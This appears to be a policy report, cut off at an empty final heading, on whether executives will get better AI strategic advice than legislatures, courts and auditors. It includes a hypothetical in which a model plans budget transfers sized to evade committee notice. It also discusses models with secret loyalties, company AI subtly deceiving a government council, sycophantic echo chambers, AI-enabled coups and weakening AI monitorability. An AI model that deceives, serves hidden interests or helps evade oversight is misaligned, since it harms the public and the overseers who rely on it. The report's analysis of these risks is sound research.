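# Unequal access to AI strategic advice between executives and their overseers

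## What AI strategic advice is and how overseers check executives

AI strategic advice is advice from an AI model on how to reach a goal when other people will react, and it includes forecasts of their reactions. A president and the committee that hopes to stop the president might both seek it before a budget fight, but they may not get equally good answers.

In this report, *executives* are the people who run an institution day to day, such as a head of government and the administration, or the leadership of an AI company. Their *overseers* are the bodies with the right to question, check or replace them, such as a legislature, a court, an auditor, an opposition party or a company board. The *advisory gap* is the difference between the AI advice executives can get and what their overseers can get. *Parity* means that overseers have AI advice comparable to the executives' in every respect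 that affects the outcome.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if only a small group can get help from superintelligent AI, it may become difficult to hold that group to account. Others expect AI to help overseers at least as much as it helps executives, or think that giving overseers a matching model is the wrong remedy. The institutions they are discussing had to cope with unequal knowledge long before AI.

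### Advice, office work and delegation

Economists have a narrow but exact way to measure the skill involved, which is strategic reasoning. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) defines it as choosing the best action by predicting what others will do and adapting to it. One of the paper's tests is a guessing game in which eleven players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who ignores the others picks at random, which averages 50. A player who expects everyone else to do that picks two thirds of 50, about 33, and one who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks about 22. A player at level *k* of this reasoning picks 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches 0 as *k* rises.

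Kader and Lee had each model play the game 100 times. Reasoning models, which their makers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, played at least one or two levels deeper on average than the standard models. OpenAI's o1 played the deepest, well beyond typical human players. These models are now long out of date, and politics has no such fixed rules. But the game also shows that depth alone does not win. If ten players pick 33, an eleventh who reasons all the way down to 0 loses to them, while one who picks 22 beats them. Good strategic advice needs an accurate picture of the particular people on the other side, including how far ahead they are thinking.

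Much office work with AI, such as summarising a budget bill, involves no opponent. The summary should be the same whether or not the opposition plans to sue, but advice on which week to sign the bill should take that plan into account. Whether an opponent's plans should change the output is a fair test for telling strategic advice from clerical use. The line blurs in practice, since someone summarising a bill for a president in the middle of a political fight will choose what to leave out with that fight in mind.

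Handing decisions over to AI also differs from taking its advice, because an adviser holds no authority. The president decides, signs and answers for the result, whatever the model recommended. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks when AI systems should make decisions about how to govern AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent system could legitimately hold authority over people. Both papers are still useful here because they deal with overseers who understand less than the body they oversee.

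Executives also had expert advisers before AI. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the president and the agencies on what the law allows. POGO, an advocacy group that wants stronger oversight, complains that the office's opinions frequently enlarge executive power at the expense of Congress and that agencies treat them as binding. An AI that finds legal ways for a president to reach a goal would do work that executive branch lawyers already do, but faster and perhaps more thoroughly.

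### What overseers can do and what they need to know

The US Congressional Research Service (2014) defines oversight as "the review, monitoring, and supervision of the implementation of public policy." Rost follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into transparency, answerability and sanction. This means someone must be able to see what the executive did, demand a justification, and impose a consequence. Overseers differ widely in how much of each power they hold.

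Of the overseers, a legislature has the most power to check an executive. It passes the laws, grants or refuses money, investigates through its committees and, in systems like the American one, confirms senior appointees. To use these powers, it must learn where the money went and what officials decided while it can still act. Rights to that information vary widely by country. According to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Are parliamentary committees able to ask for government documents?*, an Australian minister who refuses to hand over documents can be in contempt of parliament. Austrian committees can ask for any document, but members may read secret ones only in a special room and may not copy them, which also prevents members from giving them to an AI model.

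Courts wait for somebody to bring a case, and then decide whether the executive had the legal power to do what it did. Judges often know less about the subject than the agency before them. Caputo describes how American administrative law uses procedure to make up for this lack of expertise. The court checks that the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not justifications written afterwards. This may work less well once an AI can write an excellent justification, and a record to support it, before the decision.

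Auditors inspect accounts and results. They need the raw records, and they usually act by issuing reports. *Congressional Oversight Is Important* (Kosar, 2026) lists the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and the inspectors general among those whose findings committees can act on. An opposition party can offer a replacement for the executive. It must know enough to say what has gone wrong and what it would do instead, and it often has to work this out from public sources. Company boards can dismiss a chief executive, but they have information problems too.

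### Why the better-informed side is hard to control

Political scientists treat oversight as a *principal-agent problem*. A principal delegates a task to an agent who has more time or expertise, as a patient does with a doctor, and then cannot watch the agent closely enough to be sure of the result. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins gives three conditions that together leave the principal worse off than it would choose to be: the agent can act without asking first, the two want different things, and the principal cannot effectively overturn the act afterwards.

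An agent that acts without asking first gains a first-mover advantage, and the American constitution increases it. Congress can reverse an agency by passing a law, but that requires both chambers and the president, or enough votes to override a veto. An agency is therefore fairly safe if it keeps the House, the Senate or the president content. The theory fits a president less well than an agency, because voters elect the president separately and Congress is only loosely the president's principal. It also understates how hard it is for Congress to reverse a president, because the president can veto a bill that would undo an action already taken.

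In his 1918 pamphlet *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland*, the German sociologist Max Weber examined why the parliament of imperial Germany could not control its officials. He argued that officials draw power from two kinds of knowledge. One is technical knowledge, which comes from specialist training. The other is *Dienstwissen*, or official information, which consists of the concrete facts of a matter that reach only those inside the administration. Officials then declare this information secret, and Weber thought official secrecy was "merely a device to protect the administration from control," as translated in his *Political Writings*.

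His remedy was a right of inquiry, which would let committees open files, inspect on the spot, and cross-examine officials and experts under oath. He expected them to use it only occasionally, because the threat alone would push department heads to explain themselves properly. *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities* recounts that both later German democracies wrote the right into their constitutions. In 2002, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on how far a minority in parliament can use it. The ruling matters to oppositions because a majority seldom wants to investigate its own government.

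In *Economy and Society*, whose chapter on bureaucracy appears in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber extended the point to every political master, including elected presidents and absolute monarchs. Each is "a dilettante facing the expert." Frederick the Great issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, and his officials ignored them. Weber allowed one exception to officials' superior knowledge: private businesses knew their own affairs better than any ministry did and kept their secrets more safely. This description fits AI companies fairly well.

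AI advice would disturb this arrangement unevenly. A capable model can give technical knowledge to anyone with access to it, including overseers, but it cannot give them official information, which stays in government files. A head of government with a good model would also depend less on permanent officials, whose expertise slowed down rulers as well as parliaments. AI may also add a second layer to secrecy. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses the term *double black box* for AI that is hard to understand and that governments use in secret.

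Weber thought a parliament had to obtain the facts itself, but Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that a legislature can manage with much less. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for misconduct by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and standing in court, and wait for complaints. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* explains that legislators will prefer alarms because they want re-election. Patrols are expensive and turn up troubles that no voter cares about, whereas alarms shift the cost to others and bring in only problems for which a legislator can claim credit. A Congress that seems to neglect oversight may therefore be doing a good deal of it. McCubbins adds that legislators need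 not master the technical detail, only learn enough to infer whether an agency is serving their interests.

Kosar, who prefers patrols, objects that often nobody pulls the alarm, or somebody pulls it after most of the damage is done. Magazinnik cites Rachel Potter's work against the model. Potter finds that agencies use their first move to turn procedure to their own advantage. Scholars also dispute how much patrolling Congress does. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) found, in an exploratory analysis, that Congress oversees far more often and in more ways than scholars had thought. Lupia and McCubbins observe in *Learning from Oversight* (1994) that much of the older debate over delegation came down to differing assumptions. One side assumed that expert officials would mislead legislators, while the other assumed that oversight was enough to deal with this.

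The alarm system depends on outsiders noticing a harm and tracing it to its source. A competent AI strategic adviser would tell an executive how to keep outsiders from doing this in time.

### The six parts of the advisory gap

A legislature can have "the same AI" as the president and still get much worse advice. Their access can differ in six ways: model quality, inference compute per question, private data, staff and tools, the date of first access, and which questions the model will answer.

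The most noticeable inequality is in the quality of the models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it, so the leaders of an AI company may be using one that no outsider can use. Kader and Lee suggest that people with better models may be able to exploit people with less sophisticated ones, but their experiments did not have advised people compete against each other.

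*Inference compute* is the computing power spent on answering a question rather than on training the model, and using more of it often produces a better answer. Caputo notes that AI companies already ration it among users through price tiers and "routers", software that allocates computing power to requests. One office can pay for fifty draft plans and have the model argue against each from the legislature's side, while an aide with an ordinary account gets one draft.

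Private data is what Weber called official information, such as ledgers, legal memoranda, intelligence, and the contents of ministers' diaries. Staff are the people who know what to ask, and tools are the software that connects a model to the records. Kosar reports that House committees have about 38 percent fewer staff than in 1978, that Senate committees have only 10 percent more, and that over half of these staffers are under 30. But the executive can also be at a disadvantage in staff and tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

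*Early access* means using a model before its general release, and *exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. The value of a head start depends on how fast models are improving and how soon the contest ends. A three-week head start may decide a vote due on Friday but hardly matters in a two-year inquiry.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an AI adviser could help a politician pursue narrow self-interest, or could refuse and advise only on ends that benefit society. *Law-following AI*, trained to refuse unlawful actions even when its user orders them, would still help with plans that are ruthless but legal. A supplier could also set different refusals for different customers. Worse, a model might have been trained to have a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person's or group's interests. An overseer who consulted such a model would get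 incomplete answers that appeared complete.

### An example: the refused canal

Suppose a president asks the legislature for $4 billion to build a canal, and the legislature refuses. The president then asks a frontier model connected to the government's accounts which legal routes could still supply the money, when to use them, and how everyone will react.

The model recommends using an old flood-control act that lets the works ministry shift unspent money between projects "of similar purpose", or an emergency declaration if that fails. It advises the ministry to move the money in four portions, each just under the size that it must report to the budget committee, and to sign the contracts on the first day of the summer recess. By the time a judge hears the case, cancelling will cost more than finishing. The model also predicts that the committee's chair will protest but will not block other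 bills, because two of the locks are in her district. It forecasts that an environmental group will sue within a month but may lack standing, that the auditor will take nine months, and that the opposition will split because the building unions want the jobs. Every step is at least arguably lawful, so even a law-following model might have helped.

Above all, the legislature needs to learn of the transfers before the recess, but the ministry has sized them to escape its notice. If the legislature does find out, it needs lawyers who know the flood-control act and a forecast of the president's next move, because blocking the transfers would only lead to the emergency declaration. A new statute would face the president's veto. The legislature would have more leverage if it withheld money and appointments that the president wants for other purposes, and a good model could help a committee choose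 which ones. But a model can't supply the votes or change the fact that the locks are in the chair's district.

A court needs a plaintiff with standing and a request to halt the work before digging starts. It then needs the text of the act and the ministry's true reasons. If the ministry's file refers to flood control throughout but the president's plan describes only a canal, the plan is the key evidence. A forecast of political reactions does not help the judge.

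The auditor needs every transaction in the ledgers and a way to tell that four small transfers are parts of one large one. Software that reads every entry might cut the work from nine months to a few weeks. An AI model that gives strategic advice adds little, except perhaps a guess at which account the ministry will draw on next.

Of all the overseers, the opposition is in the position most like the president's. It has to keep the support of its unions, perhaps by promising the same railway jobs, and choose when to speak. It therefore has more use for strategic advice than the other overseers do, though it has less official information to base that advice on.

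These overseers also depend on one another. The committee would base its questions on the auditor's finding, the plaintiffs would use it as evidence and the opposition would use it in its speech. Rost argues that checks which work independently when capabilities differ modestly begin to fail together when they differ radically, because each depends on the same capacity to oversee. He is writing about governing AI, but the canal example shows the same problem on a small scale. A plan that keeps the auditor from seeing four transfers until autumn also delays the committee, the plaintiffs and the opposition.

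## The view that unequal AI advice would overwhelm oversight

The view that unequal AI advice would overwhelm oversight rests on four claims. The first is that executives are limited mainly by a shortage of attention and expertise, and the second is that AI ends this shortage. The third is that overseers get AI later or get a weaker version. The fourth is that executives act first, so overseers spend their time trying to reverse decisions already made. If all four claims are true, a committee or a court could keep all its formal powers and still lose most of its important disputes with executives.

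Law professors who study the American presidency have focused on what AI does for the executive, while researchers who study AI-enabled coups have focused on who gets the best models.

### What holds a president back

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that "the real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional." Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, learned as a junior attorney in the Justice Department how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern. One president cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees. He thinks even the most studious presidents have been able to keep only 20 or 30 big issues in mind, while officials further down decide everything else. Those officials can stall, misinterpret an order, or not know what the president wants.

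He describes five ways AI would loosen this constraint. AI-driven attacks would justify emergency powers that never lapse. Automated surveillance would let the government enforce every law against everyone who breaks it. AI-written propaganda would drown out critics. Opaque AI inside official secrecy would hide national security decisions from Congress and the courts. And AI trained on the president's views would give the White House control of decisions throughout the bureaucracy. The first three would strengthen a president without improving anyone's advice. The last two bear more directly on the advisory gap because they change who knows what.

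Rozenshtein understates how much the law has mattered. He names some exceptions himself. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, and after the September 11 attacks it ruled against the government over detainees in *Hamdi* and *Boumediene*. A president also cannot spend money that Congress has not granted, which is why the president in the canal example needed a clever plan.

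Another practical limit, besides attention and expertise, is the need for other people's cooperation. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that subordinates may refuse unlawful orders, that the law protects their jobs when they do, and that they may face prosecution under a later president if they obey. Leaks and whistleblowers exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison. Better advice does little for a president who lacks willing helpers. Such a president would gain much more from AI agents that did the helpers' work and had no conscience or career to protect. That danger would remain even if Congress had the same advice as the president.

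### Sending the president's preferences down

Rozenshtein imagines a tool of central control that he calls "TrumpGPT". Developers would train it on the president's speeches, executive orders, signing statements and social media posts. Officials would have to submit their memos and recommendations to it before acting. It would generate a presidential "opinion" even on subjects the president may never have considered, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. To keep it accurate, White House staff would occasionally sample its decisions and ask the president whether they were right.

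The government has already made a clumsy start. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, asked federal employees to describe what they had done each week and used Meta's Llama 2 model to review their emails. Meta could not refuse this use because it had released the model openly. In his lecture Rozenshtein cited the exercise as a real example of what AI can do for a president. He was more cautious by December, when he said in Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, that he did not know how far DOGE had got, and called it "a sort of shambles".

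Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants when the president's wishes keep changing. He asked about a military decision that September to strike an alleged drug boat a second time. Trump had since said that he would not have wanted the second strike, but Rozenshtein guessed, from what he knew of Trump, that Trump would "absolutely" have ordered it so long as it brought no bad publicity. Given this disagreement about what Trump would have wanted, it is hard to say how a model should have answered.

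Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to follow the president's wishes more closely than the chain of officials it replaces, and that this chain is weakest on obscure questions that no political appointee is watching. This answer is good, but it supports a smaller claim. He added that for lawyers even a "10 percent more powerful" executive would be a very big deal, and Goldsmith found that version much easier to defend.

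This kind of control does not improve the advice a president receives and could make it worse. Goldsmith observed that when agencies deliberate together, they bring up facts the president did not know. A model trained on the president's past statements cannot supply those facts, and officials who must satisfy it have less reason to raise them. Congress might then face an executive branch that obeys the president more closely and makes more mistakes.

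### Bringing information up

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, agrees that AI could concentrate power in the presidency. But he expects the larger change to come from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office, which he calls the Presidential Model. This model would help the president decide what to think, so it is much closer to strategic advice than TrumpGPT, which would tell officials what the president thinks.

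DiNapoli sketches a hub-and-spoke design. The president asks questions through a single interface, the hub, which connects to separate AI agents, the spokes, each drawing on its own streams of classified and unclassified data. Developers could divide the agents by department, such as State, Defense and the Treasury, or by task, such as preparing briefings, analyzing law and attacking the president's own plans. He prefers several agents to one because a fact invented by the briefing agent would not necessarily reach the others, and because auditors could tell which agent did what. In the canal example, a Treasury agent could identify which accounts held unspent money, and a legal agent could identify which old act might release it.

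Few existing rules would restrict such a model. Most restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders or agency directives, which a president has no legal duty to obey. The Fourth Amendment would still forbid using the model for unlawful surveillance of Americans, a records statute might require the White House to keep some of what the model writes, and Congress could attach conditions to its funding. A president also may not delegate certain duties, such as deciding whether to sign a bill, but reading the model's recommendation before signing is not delegation. DiNapoli raises, but does not resolve, the harder case of a president who defers to the model so completely that the decision is the president's in name only.

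He thinks the Presidential Model is inevitable because a president without one would fall behind chief executives, and even behind the president's own subordinates, who already use AI. Legislators will feel the same pressure, so this argument alone is no reason to expect an advisory gap. Unequal access to data is a stronger reason, because Congress could buy a hub but depends on the executive for most of the classified streams that the spokes would need.

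The president may not have good data either. DiNapoli imagines President Kennedy consulting a model during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after hearing from his advisers. He notes that the CIA had vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that nuclear-armed medium-range missiles had already arrived. He expects AI would have improved the intelligence too. But if the model had only the CIA's figures, its advice would have rested on the same mistakes and might have been more persuasive. DiNapoli also warns that a model that tends to flatter its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

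Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that a presidential oracle would be *least* useful inside the president's own office, where the number of decisions is manageable. This is compatible with DiNapoli's view because the two are describing different systems. Rozenshtein's oracle reproduces the president's opinions, which people who work near the president have little need for, though they may greatly need a system like DiNapoli's that forecasts what the Senate will do.

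### Who gets the best models

A president with excellent AI advice is less of a threat to oversight if everyone else has it too, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that others may not have it. They consider what happens if only a handful of people have access to AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and persuasion.

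They expect access to narrow in two stages. Fewer organisations will build frontier models, because training costs are rising, because the first project to automate AI research may pull far ahead, and because a government might merge the leading projects into one. Access will then narrow inside those projects. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they may withhold the most dangerous capabilities altogether. Ordinary employees may lose access as AI takes over their research. A head of state, however, could demand full access on grounds of national security, and it would be hard for employees to refuse. (Company leaders could make similar demands inside their own firms.)

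A leader in this position could use AI for winning elections, choosing allies and, in the report's words, "identifying legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards". These safeguards are rules that stop one person from gathering too much power, such as a limit on emergency decrees or a guarantee of an electoral commission's independence. The report illustrates this concern with a short scenario in which a head of state brings all frontier AI under a new agency, gains sole use of its political and legal skill, wins landslide victories, litigates selectively against opponents, and eventually dissolves a legislature that can no longer resist.

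The claim about safeguards is plausible because the material is public. Constitutions, statutes and judgments are long, old and full of powers that nobody has used for decades. Finding those powers takes patient reading, which AI makes much easier. An opposition party with the same model could search the same texts, so the leader's advantage depends on keeping the model exclusive. Even then, the leader may find a weak point but fail to exploit it, because a court may reject the argument. But a legislature that found the weak point first would still need a majority to repair it, and in America usually the president's signature.

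Forethought's researchers say they do not know how large an advantage AI will have over people in politics and strategy, but they consider the danger likely enough to act on. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in 2025, Davidson said he was surprised that studies of AI persuasion placed models near the top of the human range, but he expected strategic planning to arrive later than coding and mathematics. A computer can check a proof or test a program immediately, whereas a political plan plays out over months as people react to one another. He also called it "a lot less clear" that a leader could stage a coup with exclusive access to AI advice alone. The leader would more probably use the advice to get obedient AI installed in the government and the military, and rely on that.

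So even Davidson treats superior advice mainly as a means of getting obedient AI installed, which weakens the claim that better advice *by itself* would overwhelm oversight. The advice could still do harm, because overseers would have to notice and block the installation while a better-advised opponent pushed for it.

O'Keefe and his co-authors give another reason to expect a gap, even without secret models. The executive branch has more work than Congress or the courts and therefore more uses for AI. It also has a single head, while Congress, they say, is "a 'they' not an 'it'", and partisanship drives its members more than loyalty to its powers. A president can decide alone what to use a tool for, but 535 legislators must first agree. They offer this as a hypothesis and add that Congress could certainly use AI to do its job better.

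The two accounts disagree about how much equal access would help. Forethought sees the danger in unequal access and argues that if everyone had these capabilities, rival groups could keep one another in check. Rozenshtein and his co-authors argue that the president would gain a good deal even from AI that Congress also had, because the president would still command the bureaucracy and control the secrets. Rozenshtein also doubts that legislators who understood AI would have the will to use what they knew.

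### How capable the AI must be

Rozenshtein and Forethought's report also differ on timing. Rozenshtein said in October 2025 that all five of his mechanisms were "doable with today's tools" or would be within a few years, and that none needed AI as capable as a person. Forethought's report deals with AI that outperforms the best experts, and says all the risks it describes depend on capabilities far beyond those of April 2025.

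Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear how much each side expects to happen. A model doesn't need superhuman skill to check memos against the president's speeches or score asylum applications on a scale set by the White House. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that the asylum system "would not be rocket science". For AI to manage the executive branch, however, agents would have to plan over days or months, and he said the agents of late 2025 could plan for only a few minutes. He also conceded that the government could not build a system that comprehensive within three to five years.

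The executive branch's slow adoption of AI may be the tighter limit. In May 2026, O'Keefe and his co-authors wrote that AI had "yet to fundamentally transform" how the branch works, and they expected government to keep lagging behind private business. Slow procurement protects oversight less under DiNapoli's model, in which a president needs only one good adviser, than under Rozenshtein's, which depends on changing how 3 million employees work. That change could take a decade.

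### Secrecy around opaque AI

Deeks's *double black box* describes how overseers could completely lose sight of decisions. In Rozenshtein's account, the inner box is the AI, whose workings even its designers cannot fully explain, and the outer box is national security secrecy. Classification hides the details from the public, the state secrets privilege blocks review in court, and Congress has to rely on the people it oversees for information. Even if a committee got past the secrecy, its staff would lack the training to understand the AI.

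Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the American power grid at 3:47 in the morning. Within three minutes, a military AI has assessed the threat, chosen a response and disrupted the attacker's networks. An officer learns of it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders when CNN reports it later that day.

In this account, the inner box hides the AI's reasoning from everyone, so the president knows almost as little as Congress when it matters, and both lose some control. Only the outer box favours the executive. Strategic advice is usually a plan in ordinary language, so a senator who obtained it could judge it without knowing how the model produced it, just as senators judge lawyers' memos without knowing how the lawyers' brains produced them. The difficulty is therefore mainly in obtaining the document, and the executive's lawyers would probably claim executive privilege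 over it whether or not it was classified.

Opacity is also an old problem. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) traces it to 1887. New technology has repeatedly forced agencies to become more sophisticated, which has made them harder for generalist overseers such as courts and Congress to follow. Caputo thinks the courts' reliance on procedure slowed the government without giving the public much control over it. His account supports the prediction that overseers will understand less, but it doesn't show that oversight will collapse, since agencies have been hard to follow for more than a century and courts still overrule them.

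### Acting first

Emergency powers show most clearly what a president gains by moving first. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 national emergencies in force when he spoke. Under a declared emergency, a president can act before Congress reacts, classify the details, and count on judges to defer. Emergencies used to end when the war or crisis did. He fears that AI will give foreign attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, so there will always be a threat to justify the next declaration. He also fears that the president's own AI may assess that threat.

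O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that AI may let the government act so fast, and in so many places at once, that judges cannot step in before the harm is done. The people harmed would then have to sue for compensation, which is difficult to win from the federal government.

This argument is stronger for decisions that can be carried out quickly. A model could write the canal plan in minutes, but contractors would still need months to dig, and a judge could halt the work halfway. But a decision carried out entirely in software, such as cancelling thousands of permits, might take effect before anyone filed a complaint. Giving the court a better model would help little in that case. The court would need a rule that made the government wait long enough for a judge to act.

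### Losing control without a seizure

Overseers might also lose their influence without anyone setting out to defeat them. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, made this case in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. She imagines that organisations with better AI could understand events sooner, turn the public against their rivals, and offer other groups what they want in return for being left alone. This may not involve any deception, since the powerful will have better strategic foresight than everyone else if only they have the best models and data. Elections and hearings could continue but have less and less effect on what happens.

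Her co-author Davidson also takes these slower processes seriously but gives more weight to deliberate seizures of power. A leader who cancels an election gives courts and protesters a definite act to oppose, but a committee that loses each negotiation by a little may never see a clear moment to object. "Fire alarm" oversight, which waits for somebody to complain, would work especially badly against such gradual losses.

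Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, describes today's checks and balances as "designed for much more even levels of capabilities". That is doubtful as history, because the officials Weber described already knew far more than the parliament that was meant to check them. However, overseers still had human informants inside the government and time to catch up. Her argument is stronger if it rests on the loss of those two things.

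In a scenario she invented for the same article, the president loses to an AI company. A government council that runs on the company's AI advises on economic policy. When the president proposes to block the company's merger with a rival, the council's models warn of economic collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal "dies quietly". The models are subtly serving the company, and less advanced models cannot detect it. In this scenario, control of the model matters more than formal authority, and a head of government who depends on someone else's AI is as vulnerable as a legislature that does.

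Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that almost nobody wants power to become this concentrated, including most people who are powerful now, so it is odd to expect them all to fail to stop it. Hadshar answered that events may move too fast, that people may not understand them in time, that wars and unemployment will compete for their attention, and that growing wealth may buy off many who would otherwise resist. She did not think the AI of the time could concentrate power this much. She said that if progress had stopped there, she would have expected only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

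## The view that AI will help overseers at least as much

People who expect AI to help overseers think that overseers have been so short of expertise and reading time that they will gain more than executives from AI that supplies both at low cost. For example, a committee aide who monitors several agencies alone may gain more from an AI that reads quickly than an agency that already employs hundreds of lawyers.

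Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, makes this case in most detail in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*.

### Why capable agencies are hard to oversee

Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap," in which the government becomes more capable but less accountable. It began with the railways. In the 1880s, neither judges nor legislators could work out what a "just and reasonable" freight rate was, so Congress created a commission of experts. But then judges could not tell whether the commission had understood the market, and legislators met too rarely to step in. Nearly a century later, as the Supreme Court deliberated over *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

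Caputo argues that the agencies lost *scrutability*, which is how easily people who took no part in a decision can understand the reasons and evidence for it and tell who was responsible. Agencies learned to write records that would survive the courts' checks on procedure, which made decisions slower and no easier to follow. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the law requires a "concise general statement".

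In Caputo's reading, the Supreme Court has been trying to make government understandable again by simplifying it. In June 2026 it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. Voters now know whom to blame for those agencies' decisions, but they don't understand them any better. The ruling also strengthens the executive. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, observed that the agencies' powers still exist and "have just been reassigned to the President".

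AI might help overseers more than earlier technologies did. Punch cards and computers let agencies do more, but people still had to read and judge the results. AI can help with the reading too. Caputo argues that, until now, the cost of overseeing government has grown at least as fast as the complexity of what it does. If AI makes that cost grow more slowly than the complexity, agencies can become more capable without escaping their overseers. He expects this because checking work is generally cheaper than producing it, and because auditors can reuse a well-designed audit on many cases. He says he would be wrong if the cost of audits rose in step with the complexity of the AI, in which case his reforms would only add another layer of paperwork.

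AI certainly makes written claims easier to check. A model can trace a cost estimate back to its source in minutes. Finding what an agency left out is harder, since the checker has to know what a complete record would contain. AI also makes long records easier to write, and an agency that wanted to bury an awkward assumption could now produce 2,000 pages as easily as 200. Overseers are better off only if their ability to review records improves faster than agencies' ability to pad them.

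### What Congress could do with it

Caputo proposes a system that holds every major rule along with the record behind it. Congressional staff could ask it in ordinary language which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, what alternatives the agency considered, and which words in the statute the agency relies on. The system could also learn each member's priorities and alert them to relevant rules. If an agency began to read "waters of the United States" more broadly than before, a senator could hear about it at once, whereas Congress now often learns which interpretations matter only when somebody sues years later. This early notice would address Kosar's complaint that "fire alarms" come too late.

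The tool could also expose political choices in technical work. To decide whether a rule is worth its cost, an agency puts a dollar value on each life saved and picks a rate for discounting harms far in the future. Committee staff could change either number and see whether the rule is still worth its cost. Few committees have an economist free to do this without AI.

Caputo would have Congress's support agencies (the Government Accountability Office, the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office) build and run these tools. He also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical questions, or getting independent analysis from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is a poor choice for a dispute with the president because it belongs to the Commerce Department.

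For courts and auditors, Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would record the system's purpose, its test results, every change to it, and the officials responsible. If an update significantly changed who received a benefit, the agency would have to give notice and explain. Judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had put its AI through a proper audit, including an independent check. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". Judges would be deciding whether an agency followed a required procedure, which is something they are good at.

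He concedes that none of this helps if legislators do not want to oversee. He also expects wealthy parties to buy better systems and spend more on inference, but he argues that they already dominate the process, so people who start with less may gain more. That is a reasonable argument about lobbyists and ordinary citizens commenting on a rule. It is less reassuring about a president, who competes directly with Congress and gains from any lead over it, even if Congress has also improved.

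The larger limit is that Caputo writes mostly about rules and benefit decisions, which agencies must justify on a record. Nobody has to justify strategic advice that way. In the canal example, his system could flag that the ministry was reading "of similar purpose" in a new way, if the ministry had put that reading in a document Congress could see. With the ledgers, it could also detect that four transfers just under the reporting limit went to the same project. It would never have access to the advice to sign contracts on the first day of the recess. The committee would have to infer the plan from the evidence it left, though a good model might do this rather well.

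### Records that another AI can read

Overseers may find it easier to recover an executive's plan if an AI wrote it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI is in principle much easier to audit than people are. AI systems reason in written text and leave records automatically, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. An AI auditor could read every case, rather than only the sample a small staff has time for.

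Caputo adds that people are more opaque than this comparison usually assumes. An official who denies a disability claim may give a reason that played no part in the decision, and may sincerely believe it. Nobody can check by examining the official's brain. Researchers can at least examine a neural network's internals, although Caputo admits that their methods still reveal little about large models.

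This argument applies especially to strategic advice. When a president privately asks a lawyer how to get around the legislature, there may be no record, but a question to a model is in writing. If a ministry asked a model to plan transfers small enough to escape the budget committee, that request would be better evidence of the ministry's true reasons than anything in its official file. President Nixon's secret recordings of his own conversations provided similar evidence in 1974, after the Supreme Court ordered him to hand them over.

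But records help only those allowed to read them. Forethought acknowledges that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, that much of the most dangerous use is secret, and that legislatures often lack access. Under such a contract, the only log is whatever the executive chooses to keep. Forethought therefore wants laws that require comprehensive logs of government AI use and make those logs federal records. Software would report suspicious entries to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Without these laws, AI's greater auditability mostly helps executives watch their own staff. Even with such laws, overseers would have to demand the log, whereas a human official who objects to a plan may come forward without being asked.

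Records may also become less useful. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Even if a model's written reasoning became unreliable, an overseer could still read the president's question and the model's answer, which matter more in a dispute over strategy than the reasoning does. Losing reliable reasoning is more serious if the overseer suspects that the model itself is dishonest.

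### One flaw can be enough

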